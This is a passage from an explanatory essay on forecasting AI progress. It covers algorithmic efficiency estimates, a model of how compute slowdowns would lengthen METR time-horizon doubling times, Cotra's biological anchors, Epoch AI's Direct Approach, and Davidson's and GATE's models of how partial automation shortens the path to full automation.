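The differences change the forecast dates. In the earlier example, the milestone requires 1,000 times today's effective compute, and training compute grows 4× a year. If efficiency improves 3× a year, the milestone is 2.8 years away. If it improves 16× a year, the wait falls to 1.7 years.

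### Catching up and moving the frontier

Much of the disagreement comes from treating the compute needed to repeat an achievement as a measure of progress at the frontier. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The compute needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold over the period among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included.

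Mertens and colleagues found that the efficiency gain shared by the whole field was only 7.5×, or about 3.5× a year between the midpoints of the periods they compared. Over roughly the same time, the training compute of the top-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold. The researchers attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute.

The 8,000-fold figure also reflects the most efficient model rather than a typical one. Efficiency varies widely even within one company. After adjusting for release date, a major developer's model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as its model at the 10th. As more developers release more models, the best one will probably look more efficient even if typical methods don't improve.

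Followers can also distil the leader's model, which means training a smaller model on its outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of BERT, an early language model from Google, with 3% of the training compute. That is a multiplier of over 30, but it leaves out the compute used to train BERT. The multiplier also doesn't apply at the frontier, because a leader whose best model used 10²⁵ FLOP has no better model to distil.

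A catch-up rate is therefore the right input for predicting when a small company could reproduce today's best model, but it is too high for forecasting progress in the best models.

### Training, inference and data

Training efficiency and inference efficiency can change separately. A developer can reduce the compute needed to run a model by training a smaller one on more text, beyond the amount that would minimise training compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites an estimate that cutting inference compute by a factor of ten this way takes 10 to 100 times more training compute. Part of any fall in inference prices may therefore reflect larger training budgets.

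*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that three sources closely agree, with halving times of six to eight months: the pre-training estimate, *The Price of Progress*, and a guess of 4× a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The similar results near 3× a year are less reassuring than they look, because the two measurements concern different quantities and either could change without the other.

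Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most gains in algorithmic efficiency come from cleaner, more carefully chosen and increasingly synthetic training data. Patel and Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They chose a publicly available model design and a public dataset to represent each stage of progress from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and estimated the compute multipliers from the resulting curves. Newer data gave a multiplier of 12×, and newer model designs gave 3.7×.

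Changing both at once gave a gain of 1.57× a year, which compounds to about 15× over the six years, well short of the 44× from multiplying the separate gains. Patel and Han give several reasons why their figure is lower than 3× a year. Their models were small, they tested mostly easy multiple-choice questions, and they left out synthetic data and data bought from experts. They also suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, since a large model can train on a lot of mediocre text without much harm. If so, the 12× gain from data would be smaller for frontier models.

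None of these experiments covers post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning and teaches a model to reason. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from about 10× more pre-training compute. Companies publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to fit a trend. Epoch AI's survey takes all this into account and gives a guess that efficiency improves 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

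### Gains that grow with scale

The sloping lines in the numerical example have a real counterpart. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of small scales and fitted a power law to each. Above an error floor of 1.9, the Transformer's error fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) and the LSTM's to C^(−0.067), so the gap widened as compute grew. To match a Transformer trained on about 10¹⁵ FLOP, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. At about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, it needed 29 times as much. (The 6.3× and 26× given earlier for the same comparison come from a previous version of the work.)

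They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer increased efficiency 352×. The Chinchilla correction contributed a further 3.7×. Developers had been following advice from 2020 to spend most of any extra compute on bigger models, but in 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that the amount of training text should grow just as fast as model size. The older advice became less efficient as budgets grew. The improvements that helped equally at every scale contributed only 2.6×.

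The product is about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For someone who trained models on 10¹⁶ FLOP throughout the decade, the total gain could have been as little as 20×, less than the gain from better chips.

The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the baseline. Take a series of ever-larger Transformers that all use the same improved design, mixture of experts, with no further algorithmic changes. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows about 63% a year, because each new model is larger and the Transformer's advantage widens with size. Relative to ordinary Transformers, it stays at about 2×, so the growth rate is zero. Tadepalli, who needs an efficiency rate for a model of self-improving AI, lists the standard pre-training estimate at 0.99 log points a year (a factor of 2.7) and the scale-independent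 part of these gains at 0.09 (a factor of 1.09).

The weak point is the extrapolation, because the largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the budget at which the 352× applies. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. That range includes the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues' trend implies for the same period, so the experiments neither confirm nor rule out the older estimate. They are still good evidence that the multiplier grew with scale, since the steeper slope appears in the measured runs and the two changes dominated the total throughout the range.

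If past gains depended on growing compute, slower compute growth would also slow S, and the 3× in a forecast should fall along with the 4×. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., 2026) cautions, however, that developers may have chosen methods that work well at large scale because they expected to have more compute. With a fixed budget, they might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* likewise treats scale dependence as only weak evidence against extrapolating from past progress. Nobody has yet observed frontier developers working for years without more compute, so there is no record of how well they would adapt.

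### When no amount of compute is enough

The multiplier is defined only where the horizontal line crosses both curves. Suppose the old method in the numerical example levels off just below 60, while the new one reaches 70. At a score of 70, the multiplier is undefined because no amount of compute gets the old method there. Just below the old method's ceiling, the multiplier is defined but enormous, because the old curve is almost flat and a tiny improvement takes a huge amount of compute.

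Power-law fits can hide this problem. Gundlach and colleagues gave LSTMs and Transformers the same error floor, so in their fit an LSTM with enough compute can match any Transformer. This was partly justified because fitting each type of model separately also put the floor near 1.9. But most of their measurements were far above that floor, so they are poor evidence of where a large LSTM would stop improving.

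Some methods also fail for practical reasons before they reach any theoretical ceiling. Patel and Han argue that newer model designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible. As models grow, training can become unstable or run out of memory, and many design changes are meant to prevent that. If a 2019 design breaks down at 10²⁵ FLOP, a newer design can't be compared with it at that scale, and a multiplier measured at 10¹⁹ FLOP, where both designs work, misses most of the benefit.

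Even when the multiplier is defined, it can be useless. If each doubling of compute with a new method improved capability as much as a thousandfold increase did with the old one, ten doublings, or about 1,000 times more compute, would match a 10³⁰-fold increase with the old method. A forecaster using the old method as the reference would report that 10³⁰-fold increase as a rise in effective compute, while one using the new method would report a thousandfold increase in training compute and no change in efficiency.

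The multiplier is most reliable over the range of performance that both methods have reached. Beyond that range, a forecaster has to plot the new method's results against physical compute and separately estimate how much compute the milestone requires.

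## Turning input curves into dates when compute growth changes

When compute growth slows, a forecaster has to estimate what happens to algorithmic efficiency. In the 1,000× example, this was a guess. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model instead, and concludes that growth in the time horizon slows in proportion to growth in compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the time horizon.

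### From compute growth to horizon growth

The model follows four quantities over time: the 50% time horizon h, training compute C, experiment compute X and algorithmic efficiency S. Two equations connect them:

h = F(S × C)

dS/dt ∝ S^(1−β) × X^λ

In the first equation, the horizon depends only on effective compute, through an unspecified smooth function F. The second equation is a standard economic model of how research produces ideas. Dividing it by efficiency, S, gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to X^λ ÷ S^β, where X is experiment compute. Both exponents are positive, so more experiment compute speeds up research, and each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

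The second equation has no term for researchers because Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiment compute is the bottleneck, so extra labour, human or AI, would not speed up research. This assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, in which better software keeps accelerating AI progress while chips and human staff stay fixed. They call the assumption contestable and apply their forecast only up to the point where such an explosion might begin.

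The derivation takes three steps. Differentiating the logarithm of the first equation gives

growth of h = γ × (growth of C + growth of S)

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Next, suppose experiment compute grows at a steady rate. Efficiency can grow steadily too only if X^λ ÷ S^β stays constant, which means that

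growth of S = r × growth of X, with r = λ ÷ β

Here r is the returns to research, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. When compute grows as quickly as it has recently, efficiency gets halfway to this steady rate within months. Finally, if training and experiments each take a fixed share of a company's research and development (R&D) compute, both grow as fast as the total, and

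growth of h = γ × (1 + r) × growth of total R&D compute

Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. With r fixed, γ must also have been constant, so F must be a power law. If the same power law holds after 2025, we can use the equation to convert any path for compute into a path for the horizon.

### Why a compute slowdown hits twice

When compute growth slows, training runs are smaller than they would have been on the old trend, which accounts for the 1 in (1 + r). Researchers can also run fewer experiments, so algorithms improve more slowly, which accounts for the r. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for r at OpenAI. The table applies those values to an illustrative fall in compute growth from 4× to 2× a year.

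| | Compute growth per year | Efficiency growth per year | Horizon growth per year | Horizon doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 4× | 3.7× | 3.4× | 6.8 months |
| Only training runs suffer | 2× | 3.7× | 2.5× | 9.1 months |
| Experiments suffer too | 2× | 1.9× | 1.8× | 13.6 months |

A forecaster who assumes that algorithms will keep improving at the old rate therefore misses about half of the slowdown.

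Even if the second equation includes human researchers and gives their labour about twice the weight of experiment compute, halving compute growth still reduces horizon growth by about 45%. This is because training compute keeps its full effect and OpenAI's staff has grown only about 1.6× a year, too slowly to offset much of the slowdown. The calculation leaves out AI labour, which could grow far faster.

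### What ten times more training compute buys

Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within a family, S stays fixed while C varies. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, across about four orders of magnitude of compute.

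The largest models fell somewhat below the line. Meta had trained all three sizes of Llama on the same text, so the larger models had less data relative to their size. Adjusting for this raised the figure to 95%. A gentle curve fitted slightly better still. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive because it covers only two model families.

A γ of 0.45 means that ten times more training compute, with unchanged methods, makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* plots METR's horizons against estimates of training compute and gets a higher figure of 5×, or 3.2× when the sample includes only four GPT models. But the 5× mixes the effects of compute and algorithms, as the post acknowledges, because the models also differ in their methods. Qwen2 72B, for example, used roughly as much compute as GPT-3.5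 and has a much longer horizon.

In the slowdown model, a tenfold increase in all R&D compute makes the horizon about 7.7 times as long, including the effect of the better algorithms that the extra compute makes possible. The forum's 5× lies between 2.8× and 7.7×, which is plausible for a sample in which methods and compute only partly rise together.

### The delays the model predicts

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI because the data on it were the most complete. They reconstructed its R&D spending from 2018 to 2025 from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then converted dollars to FLOP with some guesswork about which chips it used, what they cost and how heavily it used them. On a logarithmic scale, compute and the horizon followed nearly parallel straight lines.

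The compute forecast to 2030 uses OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported by The Information in September 2025. It assumes that a dollar will keep buying more compute at the historical rate, and that growth after 2030 will match the projection's final year. Under these assumptions, compute stays near its old trend until about 2028, and then its growth slows.

A one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability is delayed by only two years.

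Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the growth they need comes after the slowdown. Suppose the growth rate halves at the start of 2028. A milestone due in 2027 under the old trend still arrives on time, one due at the start of 2029 arrives a year late, and one due at the start of 2033 arrives five years late. The delay also depends on the shape of F. The one-week horizon comes seven years late with the bending curve, instead of two with the power law. Whitfill and colleagues therefore treat their main results as a lower bound on the delay if returns to compute are diminishing, and as an upper bound if returns are increasing.

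### How fast compute is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. Chip supply is now growing more slowly. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from about 6× in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chips. Growth may have slowed further since, but the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The record for capacity at a single data centre has grown faster than the total, doubling every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3× a year, according to Epoch AI.

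Compute for the largest training runs can grow faster than the world's total AI compute for a while, because each new run can use a larger share of the total. If the largest runs grew 5× a year while the total grew 2.5×, their share would rise from 1% to 100% in less than seven years.

Money may run short sooner. According to a June 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. After that, they would need outside finance or savings to keep expanding at the same pace. Whitfill and colleagues also cite an argument that lead times for new computing capacity will get longer. Once investment stops growing, compute can grow only about as fast as chips get cheaper. Some forecasters expect this between 2029 and 2032 and think progress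 could then be three times slower, so an improvement that recently took two and a half years would take about eight.

### Horizons have outrun the model

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the January revision of its task set and estimates, gives different doubling times for different starting years.

| Period | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 162–223 days | 3.6× |
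| Since 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | not given | 17× |

Part of the speed-up comes from the revision. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those for newer models, which made the trend steeper. The human times for long tasks are often estimates, but ErnestScribbler found that allowing for this uncertainty changed doubling times by less than 10% in every variation. The doubling time is therefore better established than any individual model's horizon, although it depends more on which tasks METR includes than on how accurately METR times them.

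In November 2026, Faisal reported a doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days), which falls between the last two rows of the table. With Whitfill and colleagues' values for γ and r, compute growth of 2.5× a year would give a doubling time of about 10 months, and 5× a year, the rate for frontier training runs, would give 5.8 months. A doubling time of 3.6 months would require compute to grow nearly 14× a year, far more than any of Epoch AI's figures. The ratio between horizon growth and compute growth has therefore not stayed fixed, and it changed before any slowdown in frontier training.

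The miss also changes the predicted delays. At the old pace, a one-week horizon was due in early 2028, but the best models had reached about a working week by November 2026. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach a working month in mid-2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown starts. In *Straight lines on graphs*, joelbkr, who co-wrote the paper, now leans towards expecting remarkable milestones before a compute slowdown has time to matter. Horizons much longer than a month could still arrive late.

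The same essay gives three reasons to doubt that reinforcement learning explains much of the speed-up on METR's chart. First, AI companies increasingly train on the kind of easily checked task that METR uses. Second, some of METR's harder tasks let an agent consult the scoring program repeatedly, which may favour AI over people. Third, about 20 effective data points are too few to distinguish a change of pace from luck with any confidence, though luck becomes a less plausible explanation as more models follow the faster trend. If the first two reasons are right, horizons on a broader range of work have grown more slowly than on METR's tasks, and the model's error is smaller than it looks.

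### The case for extrapolating by date

Simple date trends have nonetheless been hard to beat. METR found that an exponential by date fitted the horizons of models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve did. In the forum post's data, the horizon correlated more closely with release date than with training compute. One commenter replied that this was partly because the sample contained only frontier models, and that compute would probably predict the horizon better if the sample included models of all sizes.

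In 2025 there were good reasons to expect a jump in AI progress, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and several had finished training runs much larger than GPT-4's. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had found the arguments for very fast progress reasonably compelling, and had thought it might mean an eight-hour time horizon by that August. GPT-5's horizon was less than half as long. He estimated that the horizon's doubling time was about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, so progress had sped up but without a very large jump.

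One explanation for this regularity is that opposing effects tend to cancel. Ideas get harder to find, but research effort grows and better tools make each researcher more productive. Adding only one of these effects to a straight-line forecast can make it less accurate. The slowdown model is open to this criticism because it includes slower compute growth but leaves out AI labour, which would speed up progress.

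Progress may also depend on steps that people must take in sequence, each needing a certain amount of time whatever the budget. In 1986, researchers demonstrated the mirror optics behind extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints today's most advanced chips, but manufacturers needed about three more decades to make it work in mass production. An informal fit to semiconductor history up to 2010 found that Moore's law tracked calendar time slightly more closely than it tracked the industry's cumulative investment, and much more closely than it tracked annual revenue and investment. Cumulative investment would probably have been the better guide after 2010, when investment slowed. A compute slowdown would create a similar situation for AI, so the semiconductor record supports forecasting by calendar time mainly when inputs stay on trend.

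Extrapolating from calendar time has also done poorly recently. The long-run trend that Cotra extended to the end of 2026 implied less than 20 hours, but the best models had reached about twice that by November. Both methods predicted slower progress than occurred, and a trend based only on dates can't explain why.

### Data that would separate time from inputs

Both methods can fit the same history because the inputs have grown so steadily. Suppose the horizon grows 3.6× a year while compute grows 4× a year. The history fits equally well if all of the horizon's growth comes from compute, all from things that simply take time, or half from each. But if compute growth falls to 2× a year, the horizon will grow 1.9× a year in the first case, 3.6× in the second and 2.6× in the third. More years of steady growth would not help to choose between these explanations.

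Separating them requires data in which the inputs don't change together. The Llama and Qwen comparison meets this requirement for γ because training compute varies while methods and dates stay nearly fixed, but it provides no evidence about r, which determines how much efficiency growth depends on experiment compute. To estimate r, researchers would need to follow companies, or teams within one company, whose experiment compute grew at different rates over the same period.

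A stall followed by a surge would also be informative, and OpenAI may have had one. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) says the company failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then overcame the problem in about March 2026 with a model it called Spud. The company's pre-training error began to improve faster at about the same time. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim it is certain. If it is right, prediction error followed the inputs rather than calendar time.

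The time horizon kept rising during the stall. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes on METR's revised tasks, and GPT-5, from August 2025, had one of more than three and a half hours. Someone who prefers calendar time can cite this as a trend that continued while a major input stalled, though a defender of input-based models can reply that OpenAI had moved its compute into reinforcement learning. Settling the argument would require figures for how much compute OpenAI used for each stage of training and for experiments, which AI companies rarely publish.

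A real slowdown in compute growth would be the clearest test, but it would take time. If compute growth fell from 4× to 2× a year, as in the earlier table, the horizon would grow 1.8× in the first year under the slowdown model and 3.4× if the old trend continued. Measurement error in a single AI model's horizon could hide that difference. After three years the figures would be about 6× and 40×, too far apart to confuse. Even then, if the old trend continued, compute might have mattered less than the slowdown model assumes, or AI labour might have replaced the missing experiments. Researchers would also need a record of how much of the work AI was doing to tell these explanations apart.

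## Estimating how much compute automation requires

The 1,000× milestone in the earlier examples was arbitrary. A real forecast has to estimate how much effective compute AI needs to do human work, which nobody can measure directly because no AI can yet do all of it. Forecasters have tried to infer the figure from brains and from the prediction error of language models, and their estimates span many orders of magnitude.

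### Anchors from biology

Like Moravec, Cotra began her 2020 report with the computing power of the human brain. Moravec asked how fast a computer must be to run a program as capable as a brain, while Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train such a program. According to *Biological Anchors*, an explainer on the blog Astral Codex Ten, she first estimated how much computation the brain does, then how much training a neural network that does as much computation when it runs would need with 2020 methods. She then allowed for better algorithms and for growth in the compute that developers could afford.

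There is no agreed estimate of the compute needed for training, so Cotra used six "anchors". The lifetime anchor treats growing up as a training run. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the first 10⁹ seconds of life, or about 32 years, take 10²⁴ FLOP. The evolution anchor counts the computation in every animal's nervous system over evolutionary history, which comes to more than 10⁴⁰ FLOP. Nearly all of it took place in nematode worms, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the same blog. The genome anchor assumes a network with about as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes.

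The other three anchors assume a network that uses about as much compute as the brain and differ in how long it must work on each piece of training data. A month is about 260,000 times as long as ten seconds, so training on tasks that take a month to attempt requires over five orders of magnitude more compute than training on tasks that take ten seconds.

Cotra gave each anchor a weight and combined them into one probability distribution. Its median was about 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 methods, roughly twelve orders of magnitude more than GPT-3 had used. She left a 10% chance that even evolution's total compute would not be enough. With her forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress, the median date for transformative AI was about 2050.

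The distribution covers more than 20 orders of magnitude, but *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that the estimated dates barely change if the only anchor is the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, because the higher and lower anchors cancel out. This stability is not evidence that the middle anchor is right.

### Deriving the requirement from prediction error

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, objected that biological anchors usually predict only human-level AI and nothing before it, so nobody can test them against existing models. Their alternative, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach, starts from imitation. Suppose a chess grandmaster needs to see an average of 250 moves to tell a program's play from another grandmaster's. Most games are shorter than that, so the program must play at about grandmaster level. But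 a program can also play superbly without playing like a human. The compute needed for imitation is therefore an upper bound on the compute needed for competence.

For text, the quantity that matters is L − L₀, a language model's prediction error above the unavoidable minimum. It measures how much evidence each token, or fragment of a word, gives that a machine wrote the text. An ideal judge who adds up this evidence until 90% confident needs an average of about

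k = 1.76 ÷ (L − L₀) tokens.

People miss most of the evidence in a text, so they need more of it to tell a model from a human. Epoch AI therefore multiplied k by a "slowdown factor" with a median of 53, which came from a poll of its staff. Its reference point was a scientific paper of about 5,600 tokens. To pass as human over that length, a model must bring L − L₀ down to 53 × 1.76 ÷ 5,600, or about 0.017. DeepMind's 2022 scaling law implies that this would take about 10³¹ FLOP.

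The result is extremely sensitive to the length of text that must fool the judge. Under the same law, a tenfold increase in compute removes only about 30% of the error above the minimum, so doubling that length takes about 90 times as much compute. Epoch AI's staff put the length between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens with 80% confidence, and that range alone covers 13 orders of magnitude of compute. The Direct Approach therefore removes little of the uncertainty in the biological anchors.

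The method's advantage is that experiments could narrow the range. Barnett and Besiroglu suggest showing volunteers a text one word at a time and recording when they become 90% sure who wrote it, which would measure the slowdown factor. Researchers could also check whether the method gives the right amount of compute for chess and Go, which AI has already mastered.

Because the method gives an upper bound, Epoch AI shifted its estimates down; for example, a requirement of 10³² FLOP became 10³⁰. It then compared them with the growth in spending, chips and algorithms in its 2023 forecasting model. The median date was 2029, with a 57% chance by 2030, but the 90th percentile was 2084. Epoch AI described this as an illustration of what extrapolating the trends would imply, not as its staff's overall view.

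### From one threshold to a range

Both methods forecast when AI will cross a single threshold. AI that falls short of it could still do a large share of human work, including some of the research that leads to better AI. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Cotra had written hers, therefore used two thresholds, the effective compute at which AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and the effective compute at which it could readily do all of them. Cognitive tasks include any part of a job that a person could do remotely, and the report weights each task by its economic value in 2020. AI can "readily" do a task if adapting the work to it would be profitable and take an organisation less than a year.

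About half of the world's $100 trillion annual output pays for labour, so AI that met the 20% standard could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy. Davidson's best guess was that meeting the standard would take 10³² FLOP with 2020 methods and that full automation would take 10³⁶. That is a gap of four orders of magnitude, but he considered anything from one to eight plausible.

Comparisons between human brains suggest a narrow gap between the training compute needed to automate 20% of tasks and that needed to automate all of them. People with brains 10% larger tend to score about 5 IQ points higher, which extrapolates to about 120 more points for a brain ten times as large. Davidson thought that increase would be enough to go from 20% to all. A neural network ten times as large needs about 100 times as much training compute, so the gap would be about two orders of magnitude.

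Language models suggest a wider gap. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2. From the difference in their abilities, Davidson guessed that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or about five orders of magnitude more compute. If the hardest tasks need training on month-long problems and the easier ones do not, the gap is wider still. But the tasks in most jobs depend on each other, so an AI that can take over a fifth of a job without much reorganisation may be almost able to do all of it, which would make the gap narrower.

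None of this evidence is strong. The IQ calculation extrapolates far beyond any human brain, as Davidson acknowledged, and it treats intelligence as a single scale, although AI is much better at some tasks than at others. The comparison of GPT models rests on an impression of their abilities. The 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. Davidson chose it because a single success such as self-driving cars might account for 5%, while at 50% AI would already be transforming the economy. Nobody has a reliable way to measure the share of tasks that AI could do, and the list of tasks changes as the economy creates new ones. The 100% point came from the biological anchors, so it has all their problems.

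### How partial automation shortens the crossing

Davidson expected that, without help from AI, the effective compute of the largest training run would grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first. Growth would slow to 0.4 once developers could no longer devote a rising share of the world's AI chips to a single run. At an average of 0.5 a year, crossing four orders of magnitude would take eight years.

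Partial automation speeds up research because people can concentrate on the tasks that remain. If AI does half of all research tasks, people can get through the other half twice as fast. More generally, if AI does a share x of the tasks and at least keeps pace with people, research speeds up by a factor of at least 1 ÷ (1 − x). AI can also do far more of its tasks than people did, but the tasks that only people can do limit the overall speedup. Under Davidson's guess for how strong this limit is, the speedup is at most 1 ÷ (1 − x)³. Automating 20% of tasks therefore speeds up research by a factor of 1.25 to 2, and automating half by a factor of 2 to 8.

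A simple example uses only the lower figure and applies it to all growth in effective compute. Suppose each tenfold increase automates another 20% of tasks and would take two years without AI's help.

| Order of magnitude | Tasks automated | Average share left to people | Years without AI's help | Years with AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% to 40% | 70% | 2 | 1.4 |
| Second | 40% to 60% | 50% | 2 | 1.0 |
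| Third | 60% to 80% | 30% | 2 | 0.6 |
| Fourth | 80% to 100% | 10% | 2 | 0.2 |
| Total | | | 8 | 3.2 |

The crossing becomes 2.5 times as fast, and the last order of magnitude takes about ten weeks. Davidson's simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, gave nearly the same ratio, with the crossing taking about 12 years without AI's help and 5 years with it. The 12 years is longer than the eight-year estimate because the simulation includes bottlenecks that the estimate ignores. The close match in ratios is partly luck, because the example leaves out both the extra speed from running large numbers of AIs and the tendency of research to get harder, which have opposite effects on speed.

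Open Philanthropy reports running the simulation 10,000 times with randomly chosen inputs. The median crossing took about three years, and 80% fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years. The median is shorter than the five-year best guess for two reasons. Davidson excluded inputs that implied AI could already automate a noticeable part of the economy, which reduced the typical gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. He also allowed for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work, in which case AI would already be speeding up its own development when the crossing began.

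The median date for full automation was 2043, compared with 2053 when Davidson applied Cotra's method to the same requirements. When he lowered the median requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, the date moved to about 2034 and the crossing shortened to 1.7 years. His own median for the crossing was also three years, but his spread was wider, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. The simulation leaves out sudden jumps in capability, which would shorten the crossing, and delays in putting AI to use, which would lengthen it.

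In the Full Takeoff Model, if the compute for full automation stays the same, a wider gap between the compute needed for 20% and full automation brings full automation forward. This makes sense, because AI becomes useful at a lower level of compute and has longer to help with research. But a critic who read the model's code found that it also calculates the thresholds below 20% from the width of the gap above it, which is harder to defend. Raising the requirement for the hardest tasks from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP, while leaving the 20% point at 10³², cuts the compute needed to automate 5% of tasks about twelvefold, although nothing about the easy tasks has changed. AI then reaches 6% automation about two and a half years earlier. Davidson assumed that investors would "wake up" to AI's potential at 6% and start spending much more, so the error affects every later date.

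### Making investment part of the model

Davidson set the growth of investment by hand, with one set of rates before the wake-up and another after it. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the world economy, calculates investment instead. It borrows the idea of a gap and assumes that automation rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log₁₀ E − log₁₀ T + Δ) ÷ Δ

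Here f is the share of tasks that AI can do, f₀ is its starting value, E is effective compute, T is the amount needed for full automation, and Δ is the width of the gap in orders of magnitude. In *GATE* the gap starts where automation first rises above f₀, not at 20%. If T is 10³⁶, Δ is 4 and f₀ is 5%, then AI trained with 10³⁴ FLOP can do 5% + 95% × 2 ÷ 4, or about 53% of tasks.

An imaginary planner then decides how much of the economy's output people consume and how much goes into chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital such as factories. The planner also divides compute between training and inference, aiming to maximise the value of people's consumption over time, with later consumption given less weight. Larger training runs let AI do new kinds of task, while more inference compute adds "digital workers" to tasks it can already do. Automation raises output, and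 the extra output pays for more chips and research. *GATE* also makes rapid expansion expensive, since factories and data centres take time to build.

The date of automation therefore depends partly on what investors expect. In an optional version of the model, the planner does not know whether automation will reach 100%. Suppose one possible curve reaches 100% and another flattens at 60%. The two are identical up to 60%, so the planner cannot tell which is right until AI gets there, and may invest less in the meantime. Investing less delays automation even if the true curve has no plateau.

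*GATE* may misjudge how much companies will spend, because real companies compete with each other and do not plan for everyone's benefit. It also omits shortages of training data, which could make its forecasts too early, and technological progress outside AI, which could make its economic growth estimates too low. T and Δ are inputs with default values that users can change, so *GATE* helps users work out the consequences of a compute requirement, but running it provides no new evidence about how large the requirement is.

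### Why 2050 came to look too late

By 2026 most forecasts for human-level AI fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that Cotra still got the hardest parts right. More compute did drive progress, and spending and chip prices changed roughly as she had expected. Her main mistake was to assume that algorithmic efficiency would improve about 1.3× a year, while Epoch AI later estimated 3×. Effective compute grew 10.7× a year instead of the 3.6× that the retrospective attributes to Cotra and Davidson. Algorithms account for about three quarters of that difference on a logarithmic scale.

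The effect on the date is large. Crossing twelve orders of magnitude takes 21.6 years at 3.6× a year and 11.7 years at 10.7×. With only the algorithmic figure corrected, it takes about 13 years, which from 2020 gives a date of 2033. (Cotra's own date was later than 3.6× a year would imply because she expected spending to grow much more slowly once the largest training run cost about $200 billion.)

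Cotra's main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, in which efficiency improved 1.7× a year. She lowered the figure because researchers can directly improve a narrow benchmark score, but nobody had a transformative model to improve. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Using 1.7× unchanged would have brought the date forward by only about four years, so she would still have been wrong using the best evidence available in 2020. The 3× figure is also uncertain, since it covers only pre-training and may partly reflect larger training runs.

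Others doubt that a better figure would have changed Cotra's answer. They suspect that a much earlier date would have seemed unreasonable in 2020, and that she would have unconsciously adjusted other inputs to avoid it. They point out that in 2022 she moved her median to about 2040 after making roughly five changes to her assumptions. None simply assumed faster algorithmic progress, and she attributed them mostly to further thought and discussion rather than new events. The reply is that she had only one relevant study, and that most of her other inputs turned out about right, which would be surprising if she had chosen them to produce a particular date.

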